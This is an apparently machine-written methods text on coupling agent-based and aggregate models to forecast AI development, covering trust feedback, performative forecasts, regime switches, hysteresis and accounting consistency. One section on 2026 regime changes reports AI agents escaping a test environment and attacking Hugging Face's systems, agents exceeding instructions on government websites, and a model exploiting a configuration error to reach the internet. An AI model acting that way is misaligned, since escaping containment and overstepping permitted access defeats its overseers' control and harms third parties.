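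The sign of α is also open to debate. Lai and colleagues make it positive, so more trust produces more controversy. Their rationale is attention, since people may react more strongly when a system they trusted fails, but they describe the sign as a modelling choice. One could equally argue that distrustful people look for scandals and spread them, which would make α negative. Each scandal would then lower trust, and lower trust would bring more scandals. At the baseline strength the sign hardly matters, since ρ is 0.899 with one sign and 0.901 with the other. But with mid-range values, the system becomes unstable at a strength of about 1.2 if α is negative and 14 if it is positive. Data on whether trust raises or lowers later controversy would therefore be more useful to a modeller than a more precise estimate of the average level of trust.

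### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Actors also respond to published forecasts, so forecasts are part of the information channel. Researchers call a prediction "performative" if it affects what it predicts, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys their work. Such predictions can be self-defeating or self-fulfilling.

In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small firm, published an imaginary market report dated June 2028. In it, AI has replaced so many office workers that unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* noted that the text described itself as a scenario, not a prediction. Rennison's *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street* (2026) reported that the actual index fell 1% on the first trading day after publication and rose 0.8%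 the next day. Shares in several companies named in Citrini's report fell more sharply. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip that a self-published work of fiction helped cause.

How much it helped is unknown. Investors were also worried about new tariffs, and on the same day Anthropic released a tool for COBOL, an old programming language that banks still use. Shares in IBM, which sells the mainframes that run COBOL, fell 13.2%. According to *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a study of prediction markets, researchers can isolate a forecast's effect only with a case in which the forecast moved but the facts behind it did not, or with a model that can separate the two.

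Actors could respond to a forecast about AI in ways that make it more or less likely to come true. Ma (2026) reported in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* that Capital Economics expects AI investment to slow in 2027 and fall in 2028. Investors who believe this might withhold money sooner, which would help cause the fall, while laboratories that believe it might hurry to raise money first. The newsletter Import AI (2025) argued that the possibility of powerful AI by late 2026 or 2027 could justify much tighter security at leading laboratories, even though they would regret it if the forecast were wrong. *Price as Focal Point* adds that a forecast can defeat itself when the favoured side thinks it has already won and stays at home, or when it alarms the other side into action. A forecast that an AI law will pass could both make its supporters complacent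 and spur its opponents to act.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) defines a correct forecast as one that matches the outcome after people have responded to it. Sometimes no such forecast exists. In the paper's example, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half, and distancing prevents those cases. A high forecast is therefore followed by few cases, and a low one by many. A regulator that restricts laboratories whenever the forecast probability of serious incidents passes one half would create the same problem.

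The problem comes from the regulator's sudden response at one half. If the regulator instead responds gradually, so that a forecast probability F leads to a true probability of 0.8 − 0.6F, a forecast of 0.5 is correct. A reader commenting on Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out that a continuous response always allows at least one correct forecast. Trial and error does not always find it. When the response is 0.8 − 0.6F, a forecaster who repeatedly publishes a figure, observes the true probability and publishes that next will approach 0.5. When the response is 1 − 1.5F, or zero if that is negative, the correct forecast is 0.4, but a forecaster who starts at 0.5 and revises in the same way ends up alternating between 0 and 1.

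Several forecasts of the same outcome can also each come true if people believe them. In Brock and Durlauf's model with βJ = 1.5, if everybody replaces their own expectations with the forecast, forecasts of 7%, 50% and 93% support would all be correct. A perfect record would therefore not show that the forecaster had understood the public's preferences, or that the outcome would have been the same without the forecast.

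One remedy is to forecast the outcome separately for each possible response. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster can predict many cases without distancing and few with it, and both forecasts are right whichever policy follows. Boeken and colleagues cite the climate projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as an example because they depend on stated emissions scenarios. Unfolding Atlas argues that conditional forecasts would also reveal why people disagree about AI risk, because some silently assume strict regulation and others do not.

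Conditioning works only if it covers every route by which the forecast affects the outcome. Conditioning a forecast of total compute on licensing becoming law removes the forecast's effect on the legislature, but investors may still read it and sell. A coupled model should therefore include the forecast as a separate variable, with a publisher, a schedule and a group of actors who believe it. Actors in the model can also make their own forecasts, as firms do in an agent-based model of the Austrian economy.

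### Can a total cause anything?

Philosophers use the term "downward causation" for the supposed influence of a whole on its own parts. Coupled models seem to contain many instances of it, because average trust leads to a restriction, which changes what laboratories do. Whether this is real causation or a convenient way of talking is disputed.

Those who think that totals have causal power can argue that a cause is something one could change in order to change the outcome. In the three-laboratory model, the regulator acts when average trust falls below 0.4, whichever citizens have lost trust. Anyone who wanted to prevent a restriction would have to keep the average up, and could do this by reassuring any large enough group. By that definition, the average is a cause and no particular citizen is. Supporters of this view can also appeal to closure, meaning that a description is at least approximately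 complete in its own terms. Atay and colleagues reserve the word "level" for such descriptions. Risk-weighted compute, trust and the law form a level when laboratories grow at equal rates, so one can explain every restriction without mentioning any laboratory.

The reply is that only actors, not totals, cause changes. Average trust adds nothing once each citizen's trust is specified. A programmer can replace the total in each actor's rule with its formula and get the same simulation. Each apparent case of downward causation also involves someone's action, such as a pollster asking questions, a regulator reading the answers, or a chip maker turning down an order. Even when a power grid is overloaded, particular lines and switches disconnect particular customers. Closure shows that a total is a good predictor, but not that it is a cause, since a barometer can predict a storm without causing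 it.

Both sides are partly right. The average explains why the regulator acted, but only because the regulator has a rule for responding to it. No simulation can settle the dispute, since the two versions of the program produce identical runs. But the two views tend to lead modelers to write their models differently.

A modeller who treats totals as causes will let every actor read Y directly. This keeps the model short and easy to change, but it can give actors knowledge they could not have. For example, citizens might respond on Monday to a national average that no pollster will measure until Friday. A modeller who believes that only actors can be causes has to specify how the total reaches them, including who measures it, who publishes it, how late it is and how wrong it may be. This requires more parameters, and there may be little data for them.

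Storing reported average trust separately from the true average lets a program represent polling errors. Suppose true average trust is 0.41 and a faulty poll reports 0.39. The regulator would impose a restriction, but a program with only one variable for average trust cannot represent the mistake. The separate variable also lets the program include the delay that lengthened the first restriction from 10 quarters to 28 in Run C. Hard constraints should still use the true total, since a grid runs short of power whether or not the figure has been published.

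## Regime changes and how actors receive them

A total can affect laboratories and citizens through limits, prices or news while the law and everyone's habits stay the same. A regime change alters the rules or parameters in force. People use the term loosely for three events that a model has to treat differently: a sudden change in a variable, a change in a parameter, and a change in what actors may do.

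### Shocks, parameters and permitted actions

If the laboratories in the worked example stop growing and cause a constant incident load of 0.02, trust settles at 0.6 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.5. A scandal that then cuts trust to 0.4 overnight is a state shock. It leaves the trust equation unchanged, so trust closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 0.5 each quarter.

Suppose there is no scandal, but people become slower to forgive, so trust recovers only a tenth of its distance from 0.6 each quarter. This is a structural change. Trust is still 0.5 on the day it happens, but its resting level has fallen to 0.6 − 0.02/0.1 = 0.4.

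| Quarters later | Trust after the scandal | Trust after the structural change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.420 | 0.490 |
| 4 | 0.459 | 0.466 |
| 8 | 0.483 | 0.443 |
| Eventually | 0.500 | 0.400 |

A pollster who measured trust only once, a year later, would get nearly the same figure in both cases. The pollster would need at least two measurements to see that trust is rising in one case and falling in the other.

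Lai and colleagues tested a state shock in their model of trust and controversy by adding 0.45 to the public's memory of controversy at step 25. All three simulated networks moved back towards their old levels. If the networks were closer to the limit of stability, they would recover so slowly that a forecaster could easily mistake the shock for a structural change.

Changes in permitted actions also need their own code. With $30 million, the second laboratory can buy 1,200 chips at $25,000 each. A 20% tax raises the price to $30,000 and cuts the purchase to 1,000 chips, but the laboratory can still buy 1,200 if it raises another $6 million. A law against buying more than 1,000 chips has the same immediate effect, but the laboratory can't exceed that limit by raising more money. The modeller can represent the law by restricting each actor i to a set of permitted actions, A_i(r), that depends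 on the regime r.

A regime can also give actors a new action. If a law allows laboratories to apply for a licence, the modeller has to write a rule for who applies, and there are no earlier applications to base it on.

### Four ways to model a switch

| Method | What the modeller writes | Can actors cause the switch? | Can they see it coming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled date | The date and the new rules | No | Yes, if the date is public |
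| Random switching | The chance of a switch in each period | Not in the basic version | They can know only the odds |
| Threshold | The level of a macro variable and the new rules | Yes, by moving the total | Yes, if they know the total and the threshold |
| Emergent collapse | Only the actors' ordinary rules | Yes, usually without intending to | Rarely |

A scheduled date suits a law that has already passed, and it is the easiest method to program. However, actors who know the date may respond to the law before it takes effect.

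The economist James Hamilton made random switching a standard tool in 1989. He modelled the quarterly growth of United States GNP as if the economy moved between two hidden states, and he inferred the probability of each state from the growth figures. He estimated growth of about 1.2% a quarter in one state and −0.4% in the other. A growing economy had about a 90% chance of growing for another quarter, and a shrinking one had about a 75% chance of continuing to shrink. If the chance of staying in a state is p, the state lasts 1/(1 − p) periods on average, so growth would last about ten quarters and contraction about four.

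For AI, a modeller might assume that a restriction has a 5% chance of starting in any unrestricted quarter and a 20% chance of ending in any restricted one. Restrictions then last five quarters on average and are in force a fifth of the time. But the laboratories face the same 5% chance however many incidents they cause, so there is no feedback from actors to the law. The modeller could restore it by giving the model's legislature a 5% chance of acting when trust is 0.5 and a 40% chance when it is 0.3. Estimating those probabilities from data would be harder, because at the originally assumed rates ten years of history would contain only one or two restrictions, far too few to show how their probability depends on trust.

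The regulator in the three-laboratory model uses a threshold, which includes the feedback but makes the law too predictable. All three methods are also limited because the modeller has to think of the new regime beforehand, whereas an emergent collapse can surprise the modeller as well.

### An economy that collapses without a rule for collapse

Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues (2013), in *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models*, studied a simulated economy called Mark I, which Domenico Delli Gatti and his collaborators designed. It has firms, households and a bank. Each household spends a fixed share of its wealth, visits a few firms at random and buys from the cheapest first. Each firm compares its sales with its output and its price with the average:

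| | Price above average | Price below average |
|---|---|---|
| Sold everything | Plan to produce more | Raise the price |
| Has unsold goods | Cut the price | Plan to produce less |

The changes are random and never exceed 10%. A firm that cannot pay its wages from its own cash asks the bank for a loan, and the interest rate rises with the firm's debt. If the rate is above 5%, the firm borrows less than it needs, and at 10% it borrows nothing.

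Gualdi and colleagues varied only the baseline interest rate in their model. Below about 2.1%, unemployment stayed low. Above that, production collapsed and unemployment eventually rose to nearly 100%. They did not program the threshold or the collapse into the model. The collapse occurs because expensive credit prevents indebted firms from hiring when they want to, but not from firing.

They built a simpler economy, Mark 0, to test whether this asymmetry was the cause. It has individual firms but one shared account for all households. At each step, a firm with too few workers to meet demand hires a fraction η₊ of the shortfall, and a firm with too many fires a fraction η₋ of the excess. If η₊ is 0.5 and η₋ is 0.3, a firm ten workers short hires five, and a firm with ten too many fires three. The ratio R = η₊/η₋ is then 5/3, and the economy reaches full employment. If the two fractions are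 swapped, R is 3/5 and everybody ends up unemployed.

With no limit on debt, the tipping point is roughly

R_c ≈ 1 − g(2 + s)² / (2(1 + s))

where g is the largest price change a firm makes in one step and s measures how strongly buyers prefer cheaper firms. With g = 0.1 and s = 2, R_c is about 0.73, so the economy survives if firms hire at least about three quarters as fast as they fire. The reason is that price changes make demand for each firm's goods go up and down. A firm that fires fast and hires slowly loses workers on average, and their lost wages reduce demand for every other firm's goods.

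A version of Mark 0 with a single firm has nearly the same tipping point, so forecasting this collapse does not require separate actors, but forecasting recurring crises does. Such crises appear when Gualdi and colleagues limit each firm's debt to a multiple of its payroll. If R is above the tipping point and the limit is very high, the economy still has full employment. If the limit is very low, firms keep going bankrupt and some unemployment is permanent. In between, unemployment is close to zero most of the time but shoots up at nearly regular intervals.

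In that middle region, most firms employ too many people and slowly run into debt. When the most indebted firms reach the limit and fail, households usually absorb the losses and spend less. Lower spending pushes more firms over the limit, and the failures cascade. Most firms then start again with healthy accounts at about the same time, so they run into trouble together and the cycle repeats. In one set of runs, the crises disappeared once healthy firms rescued at least about a fifth of the failing ones, because households then bore less of the cost.

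Gualdi and colleagues also tried a threshold policy in this region, in which a central bank raised the debt limit from 2 to 10 times payroll whenever unemployment passed 10%. Unemployment peaks became lower but crises became more frequent, so a policymaker who looked only at the next crisis would think the policy a clear success.

They warn that such economies can take a very long time to settle. Just above the tipping point in Mark I, some runs had not settled after 50,000 steps, and their average unemployment falsely suggested a stable state between boom and collapse. Even a healthy version of Mark 0 needed about 200 steps, or 50 years if a step is a quarter. Firms' habits are unlikely to stay the same for that long, so the state the model finally settles into may be irrelevant to a real economy. The warning applies even more strongly to AI, where companies changed their own rules several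 times in 2026. A forecaster should report the path from today's conditions rather than a long-run average.

None of this is evidence about real economies, and Gualdi and colleagues say that their claims concern only the models. They argue that the qualitative pattern is robust because it survived many changes to the rules. A sequel, *Monetary Policy and Dark Corners in a stylized Agent-Based Model* (Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues, 2015), supports this only in part. When firms become more cautious about hiring as their debts grow, the tipping point still exists, but unemployment rises continuously beyond it instead of jumping to 100%. Whether the collapse is sudden therefore depends on a behavioural rule for which there is little data.

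The sequel also adds a central bank that adjusts interest rates to meet targets for inflation and unemployment. In one example, unemployment is about 33% without any policy. A moderate response reduces it to about 7%, close to the target of 5%. When the bank responds twice as strongly, unemployment and inflation swing widely, in cycles of about four years if a step is a month. An AI regulator that reacts too strongly to changes in trust could cause similar swings, although this model can't be used to estimate where that threshold lies.

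### Hysteresis and the order of events

A change can pass a tipping point and still be easy to reverse. In the 2015 model, the long-run state does not depend on the starting state, so an economy that collapsed because credit became expensive should eventually recover once credit is cheap again. Under hysteresis, cheap credit might not be enough for recovery, because the condition that ends a regime differs from the one that began it.

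Brock and Durlauf's model of conformity produces hysteresis without a rule that builds it in. With βJ = 1.5, a public with low support for a pause in AI development switches to high support only if the share who would back it for private reasons alone rises above 60%. It switches back only if that share falls below 40%. Between those figures, support stays high or low depending on which it was before.

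The length of a temporary change can therefore matter as much as its size. Suppose actual support is 7%. A campaign raises private support from 50% to 65%, and private support returns to 50% when the campaign ends. If the campaign lasts eight months, actual support reaches 48% and then falls back to 7%. If it lasts nine months, actual support reaches 63% and keeps rising to 93%, where it stays even though every parameter is back at its old value.

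Hysteresis also makes the order of events matter. Suppose trust in the three-laboratory model is 0.45, between the regulator's thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5, and there is no restriction. One piece of news then lowers trust by 0.06, another raises it by 0.06, and nothing else changes trust. If the bad news comes first, trust falls to 0.39 and the regulator imposes a restriction, which remains when trust returns to 0.45. If the good news comes first, trust rises to 0.51 and falls back to 0.45, so the regulator never imposes the restriction. A forecaster who had only annual averages could not tell the two histories apart.

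### How a switch reaches each actor

A new law can change an actor's options, payoffs, information or connections. Suppose a government requires any laboratory with more than 65 units of compute to have a licence, and grants none at first. Laboratories at the limit lose the option of buying more chips. Smaller laboratories keep that option, but the payoff from growing falls because they will soon reach the limit too. Investors get new information about how fast the industry can expand. If the law also bans cloud companies from renting chips to unlicensed laboratories above the limit, it removes connections between companies.

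The same law can bind different actors at different times. If the laboratories in Run A grow by 20% a quarter up to the legal limit of 65 units, the largest reaches it in quarter 2, the next in quarter 5 and the smallest in quarter 7. A single switch that froze the whole industry in quarter 2 would hold the middle laboratory at 43.2 units, although the law allows it 65. The program should therefore store a regime for each actor, r_i(t), as well as the text of the law. Two laboratories in the same country can also be under different effective rules because of exemptions, slow enforcement or contracts that predate the law.

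### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave what became the standard argument against using past relationships to judge new policies. It has four steps:

1. A statistical relationship, such as the usual growth rate of compute, summarises what people did under the policies of the time.
2. What they did depended partly on the policies they expected.
3. A new policy changes those expectations once people know about it.
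4. People then act differently, so the relationship changes.

In Run A, for example, the forecaster has seen compute grow by 20% every quarter and predicts that it will reach 144 units when the restriction begins, and that the restriction will last ten quarters. But if the laboratories see the restriction coming and buy two quarters' worth of chips in quarter 1, they have 172.8 units when it begins. They then cause more incidents, so trust recovers more slowly and the restriction lasts 24 quarters. If they stocked up only slightly more, the restriction would never end.

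The third and fourth steps are the easiest to dispute. People may not notice a policy, may not believe it will last, or may be unable to respond in time. A laboratory that must wait a year for chips cannot stock up within a quarter. The argument also shows only that a relationship can change, not that it will change much. A forecaster might reasonably keep using an old relationship after a small, familiar policy change, but should be much more careful about relying on it after the first AI licensing law.

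A simulated laboratory can respond to a new law, unlike a trend line, but whether it responds realistically depends on its behavioural rule. The firms in Mark I would follow the same table of price and production changes under any government. If real firms changed their rules of thumb after a reform, the simulation would fail just as the trend line does.

In the 2013 paper, Gualdi and colleagues expect that fitting such models to historical totals will mostly fail, partly because of the Lucas critique. They recommend setting the actors' rules from experiments and field studies instead. This is better evidence, but people in experiments and surveys also formed their habits under existing policies.

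In the original Mark 0, households spend a constant share of their money. In the 2015 paper, Gualdi and colleagues make that share respond to interest rates and inflation, so that a rise of one percentage point in the interest rate reduces the share by 4%. Households now adapt to monetary policy, but the strength of their response is still a constant that a new policy could change. Gualdi and colleagues chose its value more or less arbitrarily.

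Modelling actors therefore only moves the problem, but it lets the modeller separate habits from constraints that no expectation can change. A data centre needs electricity under any law, and a laboratory cannot spend more than it has or can borrow. The modeller can hold these constraints fixed in every regime and vary the habits, simulating the same law once with laboratories that ignore it until it takes effect and once with laboratories that prepare for it. If both runs lead to the same conclusion, the critique does little to weaken it.

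### Regime changes in 2026

OpenAI paused parts of its work twice in 2026. In July its AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for work in which they could execute code. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks for the latest models it intended to deploy, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that the largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs and work on customer products continued. A model that treats the whole laboratory as either running or paused would misrepresent this pause.

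The second pause began in September. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* linked it to AI agents that had exceeded their instructions on United States government websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead attributed it to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

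Only OpenAI's options changed. Its rivals could train as before and might have gained from doing so. The chips also stayed in place, so a model that tracked only total compute would not have shown either pause.

The September pause also fits the definition of hysteresis. An incident started it, but the absence of further incidents was not enough to end it. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI itself decided to resume. In a separate review, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses in its internal systems, and they had not verified OpenAI's repairs by late October.

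The pause was temporary, but OpenAI barred internet access when training resumed, so the change in permitted actions outlasted the pause. In August, OpenAI had already described its new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A modeller who treated the incidents as temporary shocks would therefore restore too much of the old regime.

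Anthropic made two changes on 30 November that were not prompted by an incident. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reported that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic may extend this one-time delay if its safety work is behind in January. It also introduced a standing rule that it must wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. If Anthropic produced a new model every six months and lost the full 14 days each time, the rule would lengthen the cycle by about 8%. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would lengthen the cycle by a third to a half.

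The European Union's AI Act is an example of a regime change on a scheduled date. Providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. On that date the Commission gained the options of demanding information, evaluating models and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The providers' duties did not change, but breaching them became more expensive. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion that sees a 5% chance of the maximum fine faces an expected cost of €15 million. The provider's options would change only if the Commission used its further power to restrict a model or remove it from the market.

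State legislation such as Illinois's SB 315 can affect actors in stages. A bill does not change what a laboratory may legally do until it takes effect, but laboratories may start to prepare as soon as they expect it to pass. A model needs separate dates for passage, entry into force and first enforcement, because each can change a different actor's behaviour.

The voluntary White House accord on AI did not remove any legal options from the companies that signed it. It may have lowered the payoff from some actions, if customers or officials punish a company that breaks a public promise, but the size of that change is hard to estimate. A modeller who coded the accord as a ban rather than a change in payoffs would overstate its effect.

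OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a threshold rule on 22 November. Laboratories would agree not to exceed a common level of capability until they could monitor their models better. The proposal was not in force. One possible measure of capability is how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) pointed out that laboratories use different data, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing this measure. Pachocki recommends combining several measures.

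Amodei's proposals for federal law would change the options open to AI companies across the United States. They include mandatory testing and a regulator that could ban the release of a dangerous model. He argued that voluntary measures by individual companies were not enough and that only a law could ensure wide compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). These were still proposals on 3 December, so a model starting from that date should include them as a possible future regime, with a probability and a range of dates.

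## Keeping the two levels consistent

If the laboratories' records in a coupled model don't match the totals, the program usually keeps running, and a forecaster can mistake the mismatch for a real shortage, boom or regime change.

### Accounting for chips and money

Suppose a laboratory buys 1,200 chips at $25,000 each, and an investor lends it $20 million of the $30 million it needs. A badly written program might add the chips to the laboratory's record without removing them from the chip maker's stock, or credit the loan to the laboratory without deducting it from the investor's funds. Either error would let the simulated industry grow using chips or money that do not exist.

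Economists prevent this with stock-flow consistent models, in which every payment by one actor reaches another and every financial asset is somebody else's liability. *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model* (2025) applies the method to simulated actors, using a table of transactions in which every row and column must sum to zero. For the chip purchase, the table in millions of dollars would be:

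| | Laboratory | Chip maker | Investor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchase | −30 | +30 | 0 | 0 |
| Loan | +20 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Change in bank balances | +10 | −30 | +20 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A plus sign marks a source of money and a minus sign a use, so the laboratory's +10 means it ran its bank balance down by $10 million. If a row sums to zero, every payment in it had a recipient, and if a column sums to zero, the actor spent only what it owned, earned or borrowed. *From debt crises to financial crashes (and back)* (2026) links such a table to balance sheets, so the flows in each period produce the next period's assets and debts. The $20 million must therefore appear next quarter as the laboratory's debt and the investor's asset.

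The money would balance even if the laboratory recorded 1,500 new chips, so chips need their own count. The chips in all records at the end of a quarter must equal those at the start, plus production, minus retirements. Pessoa and colleagues' model of research projects accounts for work in the same way. When the equations for its four stages are added together, every flow between stages cancels, and only the inflow of new work remains.

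Correct totals can still hide mistakes that offset each other. If the program delivers one laboratory's chips to its rival, the totals are still correct, but the simulation puts the wrong laboratory ahead. The program should therefore check each transaction as well as the totals. Even then, the checks only rule out impossible behaviour, so a laboratory that spends its whole budget on empty buildings would still pass.

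The accounting is harder when people or companies move between the two levels. Bostanci and Conrad (2025), in *Integrating Agent-Based and Compartmental Models for Infectious Disease Modeling*, simulate individuals in one part of a region and use equations for the rest. They describe an earlier hybrid model that lost population because the flows in the two directions did not match, and that had trouble turning fractions of people into whole individuals. In their own model, the number of people who leave the equation area at each step equals the number who entered it one step earlier. The program then randomly draws which of those leaving are infected. If the area contains 0.6 infected people and the draw sends out one, the program sets the infected count to zero instead of −0.4 and takes the missing 0.4 from all the groups in proportion to their size.

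An AI forecasting model would have the same problem if it simulated large laboratories individually and start-ups as a pool. Suppose 2.4 start-ups a quarter grow large enough to leave the pool. If the program removes 2.4 from the pool but creates only two laboratories, it loses four companies in ten quarters. The program should carry the leftover fraction forward each quarter until it adds up to a whole company.

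Bostanci and Conrad also moved the boundary between the individuals and the equations. This changed the timing and shape of the epidemic's peak, especially when the individuals moved in ways the equations did not represent. A modeller of AI can run the same test by changing the size at which a start-up is modelled as a separate actor. If this changes the forecast much, the two levels describe different behaviour, even if the model still counts every company.

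### Trends that already include the response

Counting the same chips for both a cloud company and its tenant is double counting. So is adding simulated responses to a trend that already includes them, though this error is harder to see.

Suppose total compute has grown by 50% a year, and 20 of those percentage points came from investors who put in more money as AI improved. If a modeller takes the 50% as a baseline and then adds simulated investors who respond the same way, their effect is counted twice and growth rises to 70%. After five years, compute in the model has multiplied by 14.2 instead of 7.6.

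Policy can cause an error in the opposite direction. Data on past chip sales include Nvidia's H20s, so the trend already reflects the United States export controls and the company's response to them. Subtracting the effect of those controls from the trend would count them twice, though subtracting the effect of new, stricter controls would not.

The best remedy is to require the whole model to reproduce the trend. The modeller starts the simulation at a past date, with investors and regulators active, and adjusts the underlying growth rate until total compute matches history. In the example, that rate is 30%. A quicker method is to keep the 50% trend and adjust it only for departures from past behaviour. If investors became half as responsive, growth would fall by 10 points to 40%.

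However, the modeller cannot tell from the trend alone how much of the growth investors caused. An underlying rate of 40% with 10 points from investors fits the past equally well. The two versions give the same forecast until investors withdraw. Over the next five years, compute then grows by a factor of 3.7 in the first version and 5.4 in the second. To choose between them, the modeller needs other evidence, such as a period when funding fell for reasons unrelated to AI. Without it, the forecast should include both.

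### Many industries behind one total

Sometimes a forecaster knows total compute but not who holds it. To start a simulation, the forecaster has to construct a set of laboratories whose compute adds up to the total. Modellers call this step lifting and the reverse step, from actors to totals, restriction. *Equation-Free Analysis of Macroscopic Behavior in Traffic and Pedestrian Flow* (2014) explains how the two steps let a modeller study a total without an equation for it. The program lifts the total to a set of individuals, simulates them for a short time, and restricts the result to get the next total. More than one set of individuals can match the same total, so the choice of set can affect the answer.

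In the three-laboratory model, suppose the forecaster knows only that compute is 100 units and trust is 0.6. The table shows when the first restriction starts under three ways of dividing the compute.

| Lifting | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give each laboratory a third | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Draw at random, with all divisions equally likely | 20% | 60% | 18% | 2% |
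| The same, but only if the safest laboratory is the largest and the riskiest the smallest | 0% | 33% | 57% | 10% |

Equal thirds are also the average of all the random divisions, so a modeller who averaged the divisions before simulating them would get a date that looks certain. The modeller should simulate each division separately and average only the results. In the last row, the forecaster also knows how the laboratories rank by size, which moves the most likely date from quarter 2 to quarter 3. The forecaster could rely on the total if several reasonable liftings gave similar dates. Here the dates differ, so finding out who holds the compute is more useful than refining the estimate of the total.

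Random lifting also produces different actors each time the program runs. *Noise reduction in coarse bifurcation analysis of stochastic agent-based models* (2014), which studies consumers' choices, therefore lifts each total to an ensemble of simulated populations. With 100 draws, an estimated probability of 20% has a standard error of four percentage points.

A lifted population may have artificial features that soon disappear. For example, a program may scatter supporters of a pause in AI development at random through a social network, although friends usually agree. *Enabling equation-free modeling via diffusion maps* (2021) describes a "healing" step, in which the program simulates the individuals briefly before using the results. A few simulated weeks of conversation might produce realistic clusters of opinion. The total number of supporters can change during healing, so *Implicit Methods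 for Equation-Free Analysis* (2013), a study of traffic jams, recommends using values measured after healing when comparing the results with a direct simulation.

Healing works only if the details settle much faster than the total changes. In the three-laboratory model the details never settle, because all the laboratories grow at the same rate and so keep the shares set during lifting.

A poor lifting can also defeat the purpose of simulating individuals. In a model of reacting particles, *Towards an efficient multiscale modeling of low-dimensional reactive systems* (2012) found that one lifting led to the same steady state as equations that ignore the particles' arrangement, so the simulation reproduced an approximation it could have avoided. In another comparison, excluding physically impossible arrangements was enough to bring the results into excellent agreement with the full simulation.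 For AI, the lifting should likewise exclude any division of chips that gives a laboratory more than its data centres can power.

### Step size

Laboratories sign contracts and governments pass laws on particular dates, while chip production and public trust change continuously. Engineers face the same mismatch when they run several simulation programs together, which is called co-simulation. *An Empirical Survey on Co-simulation* (2019) describes how a coordinating program lets each simulation run for an interval and then passes values between them. The coordinator can keep the interval fixed or change it during the run.

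Changing the interval means converting every rate. In the three-laboratory model, compute grows by 20% a quarter, which is equivalent to 6.27% a month. Dividing 20% by three gives 6.67% a month, which would compound to 21.4% a quarter.

Long time steps can also produce impossible values. Suppose public attention to a scandal fades by 30% a week. A program with 13-week steps that multiplies this rate by 13 would remove 390% of the attention and leave a negative amount. Traffic equations can produce negative car densities in the same way. *A new time-stepping strategy and boundary treatment* (2025) calculates a step short enough to prevent this and divides it further for cars entering and leaving the network. An AI forecasting model could similarly update attention every day and chip production every month.

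However, shorter steps are not always more realistic. If a laboratory reconsiders its purchases at every step, a daily step lets it respond to its rivals about 90 times a quarter. The modeller should therefore set the laboratory's response time separately, so that it does not depend on the length of the step.

### Order and delay

The order in which a program updates its actors can decide who wins a race, even when the step size is right. Suppose two laboratories own 50 and 40 units of compute. At each step, a laboratory buys enough chips to be exactly 10% ahead of its rival, unless it is already at least that far ahead.

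| Order of updating | After one step | After two steps | Total after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 50 and 55 | 60.5 and 55 | 115.5 |
| First laboratory, then second | 50 and 55 | 60.5 and 66.6 | 127.1 |
| Second laboratory, then first | 60.5 and 55 | 73.2 and 66.6 | 139.8 |

The second laboratory leads only in the middle row. When the laboratories take turns, the one that moves later can respond to its rival's purchase within the same step, which speeds up the race.

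Engineers call it the Jacobi method when simulations update simultaneously and the Gauss-Seidel method when they take turns. According to *Co-simulation of Continuous Systems* (2018), the Jacobi method is generally less accurate but lets computers run the simulations in parallel. That comparison applies to physical systems with a known correct solution. For laboratories, the better order matches who can see and respond to whom. If nobody knows this, the modeller can randomise the order and report how much the results vary.

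Morvan describes a method in which all the actors announce what they intend to do before the program works out the consequences. If two laboratories both order the last 1,000 chips, an explicit rule divides the chips between them. Without this separation, the chips might go to whichever laboratory comes first in the program's list. He also describes a platform with a time manager, which keeps the component models at consistent dates, and a conflict resolver for data that several actors try to change.

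Pessoa and colleagues' research projects show how delays enter a coupled model. A finished task waits one week for internal review and 2.5 weeks for client review. The program determines whether the task needs rework only after both reviews, so faulty work looks the same as good work for 3.5 weeks. A program with weekly steps would have to round the 2.5 weeks to two or three. Such choices can matter a great deal when a total is close to a threshold, as in Run C.

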